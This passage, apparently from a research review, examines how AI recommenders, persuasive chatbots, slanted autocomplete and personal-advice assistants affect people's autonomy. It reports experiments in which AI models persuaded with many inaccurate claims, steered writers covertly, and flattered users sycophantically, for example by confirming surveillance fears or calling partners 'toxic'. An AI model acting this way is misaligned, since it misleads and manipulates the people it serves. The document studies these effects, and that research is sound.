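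The second study compared agents with real choices. A group of 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked equally many for each person. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the person's own, in standard deviations:

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of categories | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
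| Generic, picks everything at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Generic, picks one item at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Has a profile from the person's ChatGPT history, picks everything at once | +0.74 | No clear difference | −0.18 |
| Has the person's earlier picks, picks one item at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |

An agent with no information about Ines or Tom has no reason to pick different films for them. Matz told CBS News that language models predict what is most likely, which makes their suggestions conventional (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). The generic agent that picked everything at once still produced a more varied set than the people did, so its users would have had broad tastes much like everybody else's.

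Personalised agents instead narrowed the variety of categories, most strongly when they worked from a person's earlier picks and chose one item at a time. Each new pick was then added to the list on which the agent based the next one. An agent that chooses twelve films together can avoid adding more thrillers if the set already has six. When agents with the same information chose everything at once, the categories were about as varied as in people's own choices. This difference matters for Ines, who asks her assistant for one film an evening. But these agents also had to avoid everything the person had already chosen, and nobody knows how varied the person's own second dozen would have been.

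In the second study, people's real choices were 0.98 standard deviations less distinctive than a random selection from the catalogue. This confirms the problem with the first study, that a random pick is a poor substitute for a human one. The gap might have been smaller on Facebook, where the user already liked both pages in a pair.

Participants who chose unusual things themselves were generally no more likely than others to get unusual things from an agent with their ChatGPT profile, so the results don't show that the agent expressed people's individuality better than they did. It could pick an obscure film that had little to do with the participant, much as Peng and colleagues' digital twins differed from the people they were meant to copy.

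Changing only the order of the catalogue had much less effect. Some participants saw it in random order, others in an order that ChatGPT had chosen for a general audience or for them personally. Their choices were about equally varied in all three cases, with only a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders. This suggests that people who choose for themselves are fairly resistant to ranking. But these participants could look through all 150 titles and had to pick at least ten, so the result may not apply to Ines, who wants one film before bed and has thousands of titles to choose from.

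### Does AI help make writing alike?

People also use AI to write things for others to read. Tech Brew's *Study finds AI leads to more sameness in creative writing* (2024) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which nearly 300 people wrote short stories, some with ideas from ChatGPT. *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026) reports that reviewers rated stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas 8.1% more novel than stories by writers working alone. But the AI-assisted stories resembled each other more, so readers got less variety.

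Lee also reports a 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity (0.86 standard deviations), but from only six comparisons. De Rooij and Biskjaer told PsyPost that the effect may persist when people later work without AI, although they call the evidence for this preliminary.

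Similarity is also hard to measure. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that the score depends on how long the texts are. If AI help makes people's writing longer or shorter, a researcher could mistake that for a change in similarity.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines writing style in more than 880,000 texts. When language models polished or rewrote people's texts, the main content stayed the same, but the texts varied 21% to 50% less in complexity. According to SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability also dropped sharply around the release of ChatGPT. The timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the drop, but the rewriting tests show that such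 tools can have this effect.

But access to AI doesn't always make people's writing more alike. In the randomised study *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI wrote essays that were better organised than those of students without it, but no more alike.

It also matters whose style people converge on. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, describes a study in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. Each group's writing became more uniform, and the Indians' wording also became more American. The same article quotes the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who is more hopeful because new small cultures keep appearing even as some broad measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, decline. People also like to be distinctive, and some already avoid words that sound like AI, so they might resist the gradual takeover of culture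 that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Accurate and boring

A recommender that predicts a user's ratings perfectly could still leave them worse off over several years. Knight argues in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that economists' usual assumption that familiarity increases enjoyment holds only up to a point. People need some exposure to an unfamiliar style before they enjoy it, but too much makes them tire of it.

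An example with invented ratings shows how personalised selection can narrow taste. Suppose Ines would rate silent films 3 out of 10 at first, but 8 after watching fifteen of them. She rates thrillers 7 now, but will rate them 4 after fifty more. A service that tests silent films for a month gets ratings of 3 for silent films and 7 for thrillers, so it drops silent films. Fifty thrillers later, her rating for thrillers has fallen to 4, but the service still recommends them because 4 is higher than the 3 she gave silent films. Its predictions have all been accurate, but Ines is bored and never finds out that she could have loved silent films.

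In Dean and Morgenstern's model of drifting taste, Ines at least enjoys her narrow selection more and more. Knight's model adds boredom, but boredom doesn't bring back variety if the service has stopped recommending anything else. Moderate errors in its recommendations can then help by occasionally showing her something unfamiliar and giving her a rest from thrillers, though too many make the recommendations useless.

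Dolan (2026) explains in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials and used no data from real listeners. A proper test would take years, because tastes in music can take a decade or more to change. The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days, which is far too short, although its benefits showed no sign of fading in that time.

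Knight's main example is hip-hop. Many listeners disliked it at first, and an algorithm might have dropped it after a brief test. But radio stations were reluctant to play hip-hop for years, and it spread anyway, partly because people heard it at parties. The danger is therefore greatest for people who find nearly all their music or films through one service.

### Less autonomy, or only less difference?

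None of these is a measure of autonomy. In Matz and colleagues' second study, random selection scored higher than people's own choices on distinctiveness and on both kinds of variety. Someone who let dice pick her films would see a varied selection but have no control over it. Variety can also fall because a person is doing what she wants, as it would if she decided to spend a year watching only films about glaciers.

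Narrowing affects her autonomy if it leaves her with options she can't really use. On Raz's account she needs an adequate range of options, and silent films add little to that range if she never learns to enjoy them or forgets they exist. Anthony Cross argues in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* that relying too much on recommendations can reduce both exploration and "aesthetic autonomy", because services designed to captivate people reshape their tastes. Arielli argues in *Taste and the algorithm* that an algorithm may extend a person's reach, as a telescope does, but can also come to determine what she chooses.

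The Spotify result is weak evidence for Cross's worry, since the effects mostly faded once the suggestions stopped. The results for agents that pick one item at a time are more troubling, because a person who delegates might never see what her agent passed over. But Matz and colleagues measured what agents chose on one occasion, and didn't follow people over time to see whether their own tastes narrowed.

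People can become more alike without becoming less autonomous. If millions of people each freely choose the same film, none of them is less autonomous because the others chose it too. But the loss of variety may affect people who had no part in the choice. If most writers accept similar ideas from the same few models, readers will have fewer kinds of story to choose from, even if they never use AI themselves.

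Matz and colleagues suggest giving users a dial to set how adventurous an agent's selections are. Ines could then ask for more variety, or for less if she is tired and wants another thriller. A month with little variety would be better evidence of what she wanted if she had set the dial herself and could see what the other settings would have offered.

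## How far do AI conversation and writing help shift beliefs?

Recommender systems affect which arguments Ines comes across. An AI assistant can also make the arguments, answer her objections, or finish her sentences while she writes to her local councillor. In experiments, talking with an AI and writing with its help have both changed what people think.

### Talking to a persuasive chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Across 707 issues and almost 77,000 responses, conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average.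 The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

A companion study by Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns, randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Two months before the 2024 US election, in a sample of more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

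Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. That figure is only roughly comparable to a shift on a scale of candidate support, because someone who moves from 20 to 24 in support for Harris will probably still vote for Trump.

Whether chatbots persuade better than people seems to depend on how much they can write. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared persuasive messages by language models and by people, and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), newer models did better than everyone they competed with, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals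 of a major international competition. The AI systems moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who moved them by 8.3 points after helping to choose the issues and preparing for about eight hours each.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had returned for extra coaching.

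### Does it help to know the listener?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to concerns about personalised persuasion. In the study, 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

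When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. Leaving ties aside, two equally persuasive opponents would each come out ahead half the time, and an 81% increase in those odds means GPT-4 would come out ahead 64% of the time. Without the facts, the odds were 22% higher for GPT-4, a difference that could have been chance. People who received the facts didn't do detectably better than people who didn't.

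Personalisation had almost no benefit in the much larger British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds, using people's starting opinions, their explanations of those opinions and, in two of the three, nine demographic and political details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

The two findings may be compatible. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its point well. A model that makes 25 claims in one conversation will probably mention something that matters to Ines without knowing anything about her. The debate evidence is also weaker, since the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal facts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

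Other studies mostly point to a small benefit from personalisation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and personalised messages were not detectably better than a single generic one. An earlier article, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that people rated messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, but people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

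So most of the persuasive effect comes from a well-argued general message. None of these experiments gave a model anything like the two years of notes and emails that Ines's assistant can search, although Peng and colleagues' digital twins give reason to doubt that more data would automatically help. Personal information could also matter in other ways. An assistant with access to Ines's calendar, for example, could raise a subject when she is tired, which a six-fact profile doesn't allow.

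### Many facts, some of them false

In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Lin and colleagues' chatbots also became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

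The facts were often wrong, which makes this less encouraging for anyone who hopes that people respond to reasons. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or six or seven claims. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one claim.

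The falsehoods don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They think the errors could be a by-product of making so many claims. Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study had instructions to stay factual. Even so, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries.

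Listeners did little to filter out false claims. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These results fit poorly with Mercier's theory of open vigilance, at least for claims that people can't check against what they already know.

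Facts also matter less for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems talked with British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address.

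Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Strategies that got more signatures included helping people plan when and how to act, and asking for gradually larger commitments. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The conversation may have helped some of them do something they had been meaning to do. Others may have signed because it is awkward to refuse after agreeing to several smaller requests.

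### What is left later, and outside the laboratory

Several of the research teams went back to their participants:

| Conversation | Asked again after | What was left of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots on election candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| AI systems on British political issues, newer models | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
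| Human persuaders on the same issues | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points, not detectable |
| AI system asking for charity donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The donation result comes from a contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave people £1 that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and an AI system by 21p, but neither had a detectable effect when people made a new decision months later. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the debate, so their study can't show whether the effect of personalisation lasts.

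A shift of 1.9 points after most of a year is small, but it followed a single conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. If effects build up over many conversations, the beliefs of people who discuss the news with an assistant every day could shift much further. But people could also become harder to persuade, or the effects of different conversations could cancel out. These follow-ups don't show which of these happens.

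It is also uncertain how much people's beliefs would shift if they weren't paid to take part. All these researchers recruited their participants, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a study, people can ignore a political chatbot, and they also hear from the other side.

Suppose a political party invites 100,000 voters to chat with an AI, 3,000 of them do, and each moves 10 points. The average shift across everyone invited is 0.3 points. If a third of the effect is left a month later, the average shift is 0.1 points. The company behind a popular assistant doesn't have the same difficulty getting people to start a conversation, because its users already come to it with questions.

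### The same shift, three ways

Suppose Ines's council wants to build a tram line, and her support for it rises from 40 to 55 after she discusses it with her assistant. In one version, the assistant truthfully tells her that the tram would shorten her journey to work by 12 minutes and cost her household £30 a year, and she thinks the time saved is worth the money. This is ordinary rational persuasion, like Tom's honest case for the thriller, because the assistant changed her opinion by giving her information that she judged by her own priorities.

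In a second version, the real cost is £300. She reasons just as well and her support rises by the same 15 points, but she has approved a plan that doesn't exist, and whoever chose the false figure controlled the result.

In a third version, the assistant tells Ines only true things but leaves out that the building work would close her street for two years, which she would have minded most. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the 2025 studies, told Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". An experiment that only compares ratings before and after would not distinguish between the three versions. Colburn's test would distinguish the first, in which Ines could learn exactly how she came to her view and still keep it, from the other two, in which learning this would probably change her mind.

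Human advocates such as barristers also leave things out, but few people think this violates the jury's autonomy, because jurors know that barristers argue one side and they hear the other side next. Argyle similarly writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the democratic ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Someone who consults an AI assistant as a neutral adviser doesn't expect it to argue for one side, as they would expect of a chatbot that openly campaigns.

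On Klenk's account too, persuasion that uses only true claims may still be manipulative. In part of the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and had a second program choose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. A company that chose replies only by their predicted effect on opinion would be like the streaming service that used whichever image got the most plays.

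AI systems may also persuade people through the number of claims they make. In the experiments with debaters, unconstrained AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and each kind of persuader's average number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish: each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with Ines weighing what she hears. If the third is right, she is responding mostly to the list's length rather than its content.

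### Writing help that changes the writer

A writing assistant can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side.

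People who wrote with an AI assistant that favored social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone. An assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted people's own opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effects on opinion were about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions.

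Laziness only partly explains why participants wrote in line with the assistant's slant. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post followed the slant. The slant also appeared from their first sentence, whereas a series of convincing arguments would more likely have changed their minds gradually.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and other researchers, including several from the earlier team, extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people who wrote about standardised testing with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing and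 shifted less, so new information can't account for the whole effect. The second measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group didn't.

In the first experiment, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who hadn't accepted any suggested words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, suggest how this could happen. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then spent their time deciding whether they agreed with a suggestion, and developed ideas from it in their own words. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to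 appear in the final essay, even after allowing for text copied directly.

Suppose Ines starts an email to her councillor with "I'm writing about the tram because", and pauses. Her AI writing assistant suggests "it will bring more customers to local shops." She doesn't much care about shops, so she deletes this, but now she is thinking about what the tram will bring. She writes that it will bring her sister closer. If the suggestion had been about building work, she might have written about noise instead. Either email would be sincere and entirely in her own words.

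### Noticing it, and being warned

Most people don't notice that an AI assistant's suggestions are biased or that they are being influenced. In the 2023 study, only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

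In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, also said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were less receptive to a chatbot they had been led to see as politically biased. That chatbot was challenging people's misconceptions, so a warning can also help people hold on to false beliefs. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people doing a classification task picked up less of an AI system's bias after learning that such systems make errors.

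One possible reason for the difference is that a warning is meant to make people distrust a source. In a conversation, Ines can see which claims came from the chatbot and discount them. When she writes with an assistant, the ideas end up in her own sentences, which she has no reason to distrust. But the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, and Williams-Ceci also mentions that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written.

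### Why this is closer to the disputed case

When a chatbot tries to persuade Ines, she can question its claims, and she knows, or could work out, that it is arguing for something. If its claims are false, she has a clear complaint. A writing assistant may tell her nothing false and put no pressure on her. She asks for its help, accepts only the words she likes, and stands by what she wrote. Yet she may end up with a different opinion from the one she would have formed alone. Her case is then close to what the erosion view describes, in which a person loses control without force or deceit.

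In the experiments, the researchers chose the slant and hid it from most participants. Susser and colleagues could reasonably call that covert influence, so the experiments are not clean examples. It is less clear whether everyday assistants exert covert influence, because, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, a language model can favour one opinion by accident, without its makers knowing. An accidental slant would probably be much weaker than the one in the 2023 experiment, where 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the chosen side, and its effect on opinions might be weaker too. But Ines may write with the same assistant every day for years, and the experiments measured opinions only shortly after a single session. It is unknown how long the shift lasts or whether repeated use adds to it.

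The failed debriefings also complicate Colburn's test. People who learned after writing that the assistant was biased kept their shifted opinions, so they seem to pass it. But most participants didn't believe the bias had affected them, and someone who thinks it influenced only other people hasn't really learned where her own opinion came from.

A replay like the one Bhat and colleagues used in their interviews might work better than a general warning. It could show Ines that she was about to write something else when the suggestion appeared, and she could then decide which of the two she meant.

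## Do people hand over personal decisions to AI?

An assistant affects Ines's life more by telling her how to answer a friend or whether to leave a job than by shifting her opinion of a tram line. Many people take such advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 British adults. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a casual conversation.

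The advice may still have been sensible. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' answers to personal questions above the top-voted answers on Reddit, including for effectiveness and warmth. Following good advice is not obviously a loss, so we learn little about autonomy from finding that people often follow it. It would be more useful to know how often people form beliefs, make judgements or take actions that they would reject if they saw what had happened.

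### A narrower idea of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, is the largest attempt to measure whether people hand over personal decisions to AI. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to clear a forest for a development. An AI assistant might wrongly convince a resident that the land is only scrub. It might get the facts right but pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic growth above wildlife. Or she might know the facts and what she wants, but be short of time and submit an AI-written comment that argues for something different.

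Losing a skill counts as situational disempowerment only if the person needed it to see her situation accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgement. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device can still get where she wants to go, so her loss doesn't count. Deference doesn't count by itself, since children defer to their parents and some adults choose to let others direct them. By this definition, Ines loses nothing when the assistant picks her films, provided her evenings fit her values. Wall would disagree, so a low rate of situational disempowerment would not show that people still run their own lives in Wall's sense.

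Chat transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. The potential for disempowerment is always present, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her own interests.

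The definition excludes deference, but the risk ratings depend heavily on it. A conversation could be rated "moderate" because the user kept asking "what should I do", even if every answer suited her.

### 1.5 million conversations

The data were conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message.

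| What the rating model found | Share of conversations | In 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs that a user had made value judgements that weren't her own | None | None |

The researchers consider 100 million a conservative estimate of a popular chatbot's daily conversations. At that scale, a problem in fewer than one conversation in a thousand could still occur tens of thousands of times a day, though one troubled person may account for many of those conversations.

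The risk was much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one risk, as were about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If Ines discussed her relationships with such an assistant three times a week, and her conversations were typical, about 12 of them a year would be rated moderate or severe.

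When beliefs were at risk, the assistant agreed too readily more often than it made things up, which was rare. For example, it told users who thought they were under surveillance that this was "CONFIRMED". In conversations about values, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In conversations about actions, it wrote full romantic messages for users, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users had usually asked for this kind of help, and few objected to it.

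### How much the rates can tell us

Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could distort the count. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The first filter caused errors in the other direction by discarding just over a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

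The figures for distortions that took effect are probably too low. Someone who regretted a message a week later would be counted only if they returned to the same conversation and said so. Most users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and a person whose values had drifted might never notice, so finding no distorted value judgements is weak evidence that there were none. The model also rated each conversation separately, so the ratings couldn't show the slow growth in reliance that the erosion view describes.

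Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in low numbers and also built the models that did the rating. But the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that the danger was serious. The team published its rating instructions, so other companies can run the same test on their own assistants.

### Users approved

The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three risks, conversations rated moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because the rating model often identified those cases by the user's regret.

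Risky conversations became more common in this sample over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, and the researchers don't know what caused it. People were discussing personal subjects more often, but the rate of risky conversations also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Better models may also have given people fewer basic mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the feedback.

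Users' approval matters because companies use it in training. A preference model is a program that learns to score replies roughly as people would, and training then steers the assistant towards replies that score highly. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering, so the model's scores neither favoured nor penalised such replies on these prompts.

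### Flattery

High ratings don't show that people liked being disempowered, since those conversations may have been better in other ways. Experiments can separate the effect of disempowerment from those other differences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

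The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. One reason may be that the flattering version mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

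People nevertheless rated the flattering version's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. People called the flattering and critical versions "objective" or "fair" about equally often. In a later version of the research, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and find that even a single conversation can make people less willing to take responsibility.

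The experiment with real conflicts had no neutral assistant, so it can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The evidence on dependence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, because people who say after one conversation that they would use an assistant again may still be able to manage without it.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The assistant had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire participants had filled in for the second, and no personal information for the third. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed. The two groups with personalised assistants were less receptive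 to advice on the first day than the third group, and at no point felt detectably closer to the assistant. Repeated use seems to have influenced people more than personalisation did.

By the end of the study, people in two of the groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than they had been at the start, but people whose assistant used the questionnaire were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant drawing on a bank of collected facts seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, a fairly minor design choice could affect whether people keep talking to their friends about personal problems.

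However, everyone in the study used an AI, so the study can't show how people's comfort would have changed without one. The groups ended up with similar confidence in their own abilities and similar levels of regret, but this is not very informative for the same reason.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people check an AI's answers when, unlike with flattery, they aren't hoping to hear a particular one. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, rather than using the AI to help with their own reasoning.

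Participants solved seven puzzles of a kind that has a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say that the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, chosen at random. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, whether or not they chose to consult it:

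| | No AI available | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

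Consulting the chatbot was still reasonable. With a chatbot that was right half the time, people would solve about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. If they kept using it the same way, they would do as well as without it even if it were right only about 36% of the time. This supports the erosion view's claim that deferring can be reasonable each time, even for someone who rarely checks the answers.

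In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful by paying some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% under ordinary conditions. But they also did much better without AI, so the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for the others. The scores without AI in this experiment come from one puzzle per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 could be chance. The payment and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general without specifically protecting them against bad advice.

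The same help would be hard to offer with personal decisions, because nobody can tell Ines ten seconds later whether she applied for the right job. She might check advice about her own life more carefully than the answer to a puzzle, but mistakes would also be harder to spot. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles can't establish a claim that broad.

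### After the AI is gone

The erosion view also predicts that people who rely on AI will get worse at deciding without it. Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments come closest to testing this, because participants had to solve one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot. Under ordinary conditions, 47% got it right in the second experiment and 42% in the third. People in the first experiment who never had a chatbot scored 46%, so there is no sign that a few minutes of access weakened reasoning. But some participants got this puzzle before they had used the chatbot, and a few minutes of access is much shorter than Ines's two years.

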